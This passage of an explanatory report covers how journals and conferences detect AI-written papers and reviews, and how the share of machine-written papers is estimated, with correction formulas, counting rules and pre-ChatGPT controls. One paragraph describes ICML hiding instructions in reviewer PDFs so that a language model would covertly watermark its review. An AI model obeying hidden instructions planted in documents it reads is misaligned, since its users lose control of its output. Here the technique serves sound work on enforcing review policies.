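Shah picked the ten informally from a pile of weak submissions and included no comparison group of good papers, so the trial can't show how often a competent author would fail such a conversation because of nerves or poor English. The conversation also can't show who wrote the text. An author who understood the experiment well would pass even if a chatbot wrote it up, while someone who wrote every word of a muddled paper might fail. This is an advantage for a journal that cares more about responsibility than wording.

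From January 2027, TMLR will ask some authors to take an interview before their submission gets a full review. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) explains that an automated system will ask the questions because there would be too many interviews for the editors to handle. STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, now requires a video in which the authors explain their paper.

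The strongest evidence comes from watermarks that a conference plants itself. ICML, another machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers in 2026. As Saha and colleagues explain, a language model given the PDF would follow the instructions and embed a covert watermark in its review. Organizers can calculate the chance of a false match in advance, and it doesn't depend on the reviewer's style. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to use no language model. A person checked every case, and ICML rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had written such reviews. Editors can't use this method on manuscripts because they don't control what an author gives to the model.

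### Testing for a breach of the rule

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that the usual detector estimates whether a model wrote the text, when a conference needs to know whether somebody broke its rule. Most rules allow a reviewer to write a full assessment and have a chatbot correct the English, but the resulting review may get a high score. A reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot breaks those rules, yet the review gets a low score if the reviewer then writes it by hand.

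Disclosure rules also differ between conferences. In 2026, ICLR required authors to mention routine language editing, but the main NeurIPS conference didn't. A paper with undisclosed language editing could therefore break the rules at ICLR but not at NeurIPS, even with the same classifier score.

Their proposal, which they call policy-conditioned detection, makes the rule one of the inputs. The detector, or rather the whole procedure around it, computes

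*D*(*x*, *d*, *t*, *ρ*, *π*, *e*) → *r*,

where *x* is the text, *d* the field of activity, *t* the task, *ρ* the person's role, *π* the rule that applies and *e* any evidence besides the text. The result *r* is a report that weighs two hypotheses:

- *H*₀: the author produced the text in a way that the rule permits.
- *H*₁: the author produced it in a way that the rule prohibits.

The position papers place copy-editing under *H*₀ and drafting by a model under *H*₁. The false positive rate is then the share of permitted texts, including copy-edited ones, that the procedure flags. This is the rate used in Bayes' rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want a conference to set the false positive rate it will tolerate before it sees any cases, since only then can it choose honestly.

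The report on a flag should also state its limits, and sometimes it should conclude that the evidence is insufficient. One example gives a probability of 0.38 that the reviewer used prohibited drafting, and adds that the calibration is weak for reviews of under 300 words. An author can argue with a statement like that, but "the detector returned 0.87" gives them nothing to rebut.

To test such a procedure, the builders would start from human drafts or notes, process them in permitted and prohibited ways, and measure how many of each the procedure flags. They would repeat the test with four levels of evidence: the text alone, the text with a disclosure, the text with records from approved tools, and a nearly complete record of how the author worked. This would show how much each kind of evidence helps. With a complete record, the editor only has to check what the author did and hardly needs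 the detector. When a new model comes out, the builders can repeat the same processing with it, and when a rule changes, they can relabel the processed texts as permitted or prohibited.

The consequences of a flag should rise in steps, from no action to a request for clarification, a structured disclosure, a human investigation and finally a penalty. Each step needs stronger evidence than the one before, and the detector's report alone is never enough for a penalty. NeurIPS followed part of this scheme by writing a specific rule, testing permitted and prohibited uses, and asking for more evidence in the less certain cases. But it rejected 77 papers on the detector's score alone and didn't let their authors respond.

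Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia concede that their proposal is hard to carry out because rules are ambiguous, people conceal their tools, and examples of real writing processes are expensive to collect. They add that the most informative records are also the most invasive, and warn that a conference that logs its reviewers' keystrokes "has traded one governance failure for another". They accept ordinary detection where the rule bans all model-generated text. But much of what they ask for needs no new technology. A journal can write down which uses it allows, which error rate it accepts and how an author can appeal, whatever detector it buys.

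### Screening papers or judging them on quality alone

Even a perfect detector might be a poor guide to which papers deserve review. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, works this out with three kinds of author. Type A has the ideas and does much of the writing. Type B leaves both the thinking and the writing to AI. Type C has the ideas but lets AI write them up. A detector flags B and C alike and almost never A, so the chance that a flagged paper comes from type B is roughly

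*p*(B) ÷ (*p*(B) + *p*(C)),

where *p*(B) and *p*(C) are the shares of those types among the submissions. The detector's own errors have nearly dropped out.

Suppose that 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, and that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through. Rejecting a flagged paper is then worthwhile only if the chance that its author is type B is above two-thirds. With these shares, the chance is exactly two-thirds. If type C makes up 25% of authors, the chance falls to 62%, and the editor shouldn't reject on the flag alone. The editor also shouldn't do so if the original shares hold but a wrongful rejection is three times as bad. Hullman says these shares are made up. The result would be different under the NeurIPS rule, because it prohibits what type C does.

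Hullman still favors screening, arguing that the time reviewers lose on questionable machine-written papers at present harms science more than discouraging authors from writing with AI does. In later posts, gathered with *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* (2026), Hullman goes further and urges conferences to reject papers that Pangram flags as mostly AI-written. Hullman asks why three or more reviewers should spend time on a paper if its author won't take the trouble to show that a responsible person is behind it.

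The posts also defend Pangram's record. The company counts a human document as a false positive if the detector labels even one segment as AI-generated or AI-assisted, a far stricter standard than NeurIPS's threshold of 80% of windows. An audit by the research group Epoch AI found no false positives on 495 human passages. The company offered a reward for errors, and the first false positive it reported on a long text from before 2020 was a poem that repeats six words four thousand times. These results come from text written without AI. They are good evidence that a paper whose full text scores 100% was written with help from a model, but they don't show whether that help was allowed.

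Hullman also warns that once a detector is used to decide which papers get read, authors will put effort into avoiding long dashes and other supposed signs of AI, which does nothing to improve the research.

Munger wants editors to reject bad machine-written papers for their poor quality. Robin, a reader of Hullman's first post, similarly argues that it doesn't matter who wrote a paper if it is well written and convincing and makes a real contribution. Robin sees the underlying problem as conferences receiving far too many papers. Another participant, Andrew, replied that a chatbot could turn a textbook chapter into a readable and accurate review article. A journal that judged only quality might well publish it, and its readers would have no reference to the textbook.

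TMLR is introducing interviews and raising its standard of quality. Its editors will treat research that someone could do with a few generic prompts to an AI system as a class project, and will expect submissions to be substantially more ambitious. Rejecting a paper on those grounds doesn't involve accusing anyone, and the author can dispute the decision by pointing to the work. But someone has to read each paper first, which a journal with a few dozen submissions a month can probably manage. The NeurIPS chairs had 969 position papers and were trying to spare their reviewers that work.

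## Estimating how many papers are machine-written

Conference chairs and publishers also want to know how common machine-written papers are. Estimating this is easier than judging a single submission, because a detector's error rate is predictable across a large collection even if nobody can tell which papers it misclassifies.

A poor detector might catch 60% of machine-written papers and wrongly flag 10% of human ones. In a collection of 10,000 papers, 2,000 of them machine-written, it would flag about 1,200 machine-written papers and about 800 human ones. Two in five flags would be wrong, so an editor shouldn't reject a paper because of one. But the total number of flags would stay close to 2,000 in another sample of 10,000 papers from the same source, since chance alone would rarely change it by more than 80.

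The flags come from two groups:

flagged share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate.

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate).

For the poor detector this is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10), or 20%, which is the correct share. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how many people have a disease from an imperfect screening test. It works only if the two error rates are accurate. If the detector's false positive rate is really 12%, the same 2,000 flags mean that 17% of the papers are machine-written rather than 20%, and a bigger sample doesn't remove this error.

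### How the generator changes the answer

Suppose Pangram flags 15% of a journal's abstracts. Its false positive rate on old PNAS abstracts was 0.02%. The table shows the true share of machine-written abstracts under three assumptions about the language models the authors used.

| Generator | True positive rate | True share if 15% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 only | 93.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer equally | about 57% | 26% |
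| Muse-Glimmer only | 20.2% | 74% |

The top and bottom rates are the best and worst that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram 3.3.2 on rewritten abstracts. False positives have little effect here; ignoring them changes the first estimate by about 0.02 percentage points. The estimate depends almost entirely on which models the papers' authors used, which a journal seldom knows. Muse-Glimmer came out in August 2026, so the 74% can't apply to older papers, but Pangram's miss rate also varied widely among the older models.

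This also affects trends. If 40% of a journal's abstracts were machine-written and all their authors switched from GPT-5 to Muse-Glimmer, the flagged share would fall from 37% to 8%. Someone looking only at the flags would conclude that most authors had stopped using AI.

Comparisons between fields have the same problem. Across all 23 models, Pangram caught 54.8% of the rewrites in health and 73.5% in the social sciences. If it flagged 15% of the papers in each field, the true share would therefore be 27% in health and 20% in the social sciences.

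Visokay and colleagues handled this more carefully in their study of web pages. They let each detector's error rates differ between groups of pages and change after 2022, and included the uncertainty about those rates in their estimate. They estimate that 22.9% to 24.4% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. But their true positive rates come from benchmark texts, so the range is too narrow if people publish text from models that are harder to detect than those in the benchmarks.

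### The main estimates

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) studied papers on arXiv, the preprint site. arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science in October 2025, saying that many of them were machine-written. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) looked at economics papers on arXiv and working papers from the NBER, an American research organisation. Both studies used Pangram's detector, and Pangram itself scored the submissions to ICLR 2026. *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) used another detector, MELD. Huang and colleagues applied their own LaTeX detector to arXiv papers that contain proofs, taking one proof and one passage of prose from each.

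| Study | Papers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Antoniak | Computer science on arXiv, 2025, 100 papers a month | Title and abstract labelled at least "Possibly AI" | 43.3% of review papers, 23.3% of others |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham | Economics on arXiv; NBER working papers | At least one flagged window of 300 words | Almost 50%; roughly 25% |
| Pangram | About 19,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 | More than half of the text flagged | 9% |
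| Noichl | 11,954 published philosophy papers, 2021–2026 | Share of all text above the threshold | Around 12% in 2026 |
| Huang and colleagues | Mathematics on arXiv, August 2026 | Flagged passages | 23.1% of prose, 17.6% of proofs |

These figures can't be compared directly. Almost half of economics papers have at least one flagged window, and 9% of ICLR submissions are more than half flagged. The second threshold is higher, so the gap doesn't show that economists use language models more than machine-learning researchers do.

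The first row also shows that review papers are flagged more often than other papers, but there are far fewer of them. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that 4,783 review papers and 26,801 other computer science papers from 2025 were machine-written, so arXiv's rule doesn't affect most of the machine-written papers. Those counts are 39% and 19% of the two groups, somewhat less than the 43.3% and 23.3% they report elsewhere. The sample also included only about 100 review papers a year, so the 43.3% could easily be ten points too high or too low. Neither problem is large enough to change which group has more machine-written papers.

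An abstract is only a rough guide to whether the rest of the paper is machine-written. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers from 2023 to 2025 whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged the full text of only 58%. Adjusting for this lowered the 2025 shares to 26% of review papers and 16% of others. They didn't check the full text of papers with unflagged abstracts, so the lower figures leave out papers with a human-written abstract and a machine-written body.

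Elazar and Antoniak also used Alpha, which estimates the machine-written share of a group of papers from the adjectives in them, without labelling individual papers. On computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true share should be close to zero, Alpha gave 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for others. Elazar and Antoniak used these as the false positive rates in the correction and assumed a true positive rate of 100%. The corrected shares for 2025 are 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers. These imply uncorrected shares of about 38% and 20%, so nearly half of the uncorrected gap came from Alpha's higher false positive rate on reviews.

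Methods like Alpha also need samples of machine-written text for comparison, and their estimates depend heavily on which samples are chosen. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) points out that two earlier studies of this kind estimated 35% and 18% for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024.

A weak detector can make the estimate much too low, as the mathematics figures show. Given the LaTeX source, Pangram 4 catches only 36% of proofs written by leading models, while Huang and colleagues' own detector catches about 94%. With Pangram 4, they would probably have flagged about 7% of proofs instead of 17.6%.

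Three of the studies depend on Pangram's detector, so they share its errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used a different detector. Elazar and Antoniak disclose that Pangram gave them free credits for its detector, and Goldsmith-Pinkham discloses receiving $5,000 worth.

### Any window, over half or all of them

A detector gives a long paper many scores, and the rule for combining them can change the estimated share of machine-written papers more than the choice of detector does. Pangram described 61% of the ICLR submissions as mostly human-written and found that 9% had more than half of their text flagged. daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, a summary of an article in Nature, adds that 1% were fully AI-generated. A journalist could therefore report that 1%, 9% or, by counting every paper that wasn't mostly human-written,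 39% of the papers were machine-written. The 1% and 9% figures may be slightly low because the conference had removed some fully generated papers before Pangram downloaded the rest.

Estimates of the machine-written share vary even more for the position papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. These estimates use the same detector on the same papers and differ only in the counting rule and the length of the windows.

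| Windows flagged in a paper | Windows of about 300 words | Windows of about 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 70.5% of papers | 62.3% |
| At least 90% | 42.7% | 12.7% |
| All | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The 2.2% is certainly too low as an estimate of the share of papers that are fully machine-written. When the chairs tested ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, none had all of its 100-word windows flagged. Missing a single window excludes a paper from the "all" group. Even if the detector had a 98% chance of catching each window independently, only 67% of machine-written papers with 20 windows would have all of them flagged.

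Counting papers with any flagged window has the opposite weakness. An economics paper of 12,000 words has 40 windows of 300 words. If each window has a 0.02% chance of a false flag, a negligible 0.8% of human-written papers get at least one. The chance may be higher when an author has a model polish the whole paper. At 3% per window, the rate found for polished peer reviews, about 70% of such papers would get at least one flag. Goldsmith-Pinkham's figure of almost 50% could therefore include many papers whose authors used a model only to polish the English.

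The chairs of a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, scored their submissions using the NeurIPS method. The workshop received 801 submissions, up from 143 in 2024. More than 90% of spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their windows flagged, while rejected papers had the most flagged text. The estimate for peer reviews again depended on the counting rule, since half of the reviews had at least one flagged window but only 17% were flagged throughout.

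Noichl's figure of 12% is a share of text rather than of papers, so it doesn't depend on a rule for which papers count as machine-written. It would be the same if 12% of philosophers had let a model write everything or if every philosopher had let it write 12% of each paper, so an editor can't use it to work out how many authors used a model.

### Checking against papers from before ChatGPT

As a control, nearly all these studies run the detector on papers from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody could have used a language model, and treat every flag as an error. Pangram flagged none of the computer science papers from 2020 to 2022 that Elazar and Antoniak tested, and almost none of the economics papers from 2022. Huang and colleagues' detector flagged 0.008% of proofs and 0.003% of prose passages from 2018, 2019 and 2021.

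The control rules out the simplest objection, that the detector mistakes a field's ordinary prose for machine writing. When the false positive rate is close to zero, correcting for the detector's errors can only raise the flagged share. If the detector flags 15% of papers, at least 15% contain wording it classifies as machine-written.

The control has to use the same counting rule as the headline estimate. On the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays that Isley and colleagues tested, Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when texts it labelled "Mixed" also counted as machine-written. A study that counts mixed texts in 2026 but only fully machine-written ones in its control will underestimate its false positive rate.

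The control papers should also resemble the recent ones in field and country. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares estimates of AI use based on one pooled set of older papers with those based on a separate set for each country and field. The pooled estimates were too high in economics, psychology and computer science, where human writing already resembled a chatbot's. They were too low in mathematics and the biomedical sciences, and in countries such as Russia, Brazil and Japan.

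Testing a detector on old papers can't show how many machine-written papers it misses, or whether people now write more like chatbots without using one. Some of the old papers may also have been in the detector's training data.

The old papers also contain no AI-polished text, and Karr and colleagues found that detectors often flag human abstracts that a model has reworded. To separate polished text from generated text, Huang and colleagues trained a version of their detectors with a third class, for human passages that a model had rewritten for fluency and clarity. It labelled at most 1.1% of the windows in recent arXiv papers as polished in any month, while the share labelled AI-generated reached 31.1%. Huang and colleagues infer that authors now commonly go beyond polishing. That may well be true, but their polished training passages all came from one prompt and one round of rewriting.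 An author who revises a draft over several exchanges with a chatbot could produce text that resembles the generated class more closely, even if every idea in it is the author's.

### Excess vocabulary as a cross-check

Some researchers estimate AI use without a detector, from words that became more common after ChatGPT's release. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) found that models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues later improved the method by treating a word as a very weak detector and applying the same correction. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected from the trend up to 2022. Even if models put "these" in every abstract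 they process, they must have processed at least (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 25%, of the abstracts. With sets of words that nearly every AI-edited text contains, the estimate for that month rises to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. These figures are much higher than those from detectors, partly because they include papers in which a model edited only a passage, and probably also because detectors miss a lot of edited text. The word-based figures also depend on a guess about how people would write today if chatbots didn't exist. According to a study that found AI assistance in more than half of recent astronomy papers, "every estimate in this literature rests on the model chosen for it" (quoted in telescoper, 2026, *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*).
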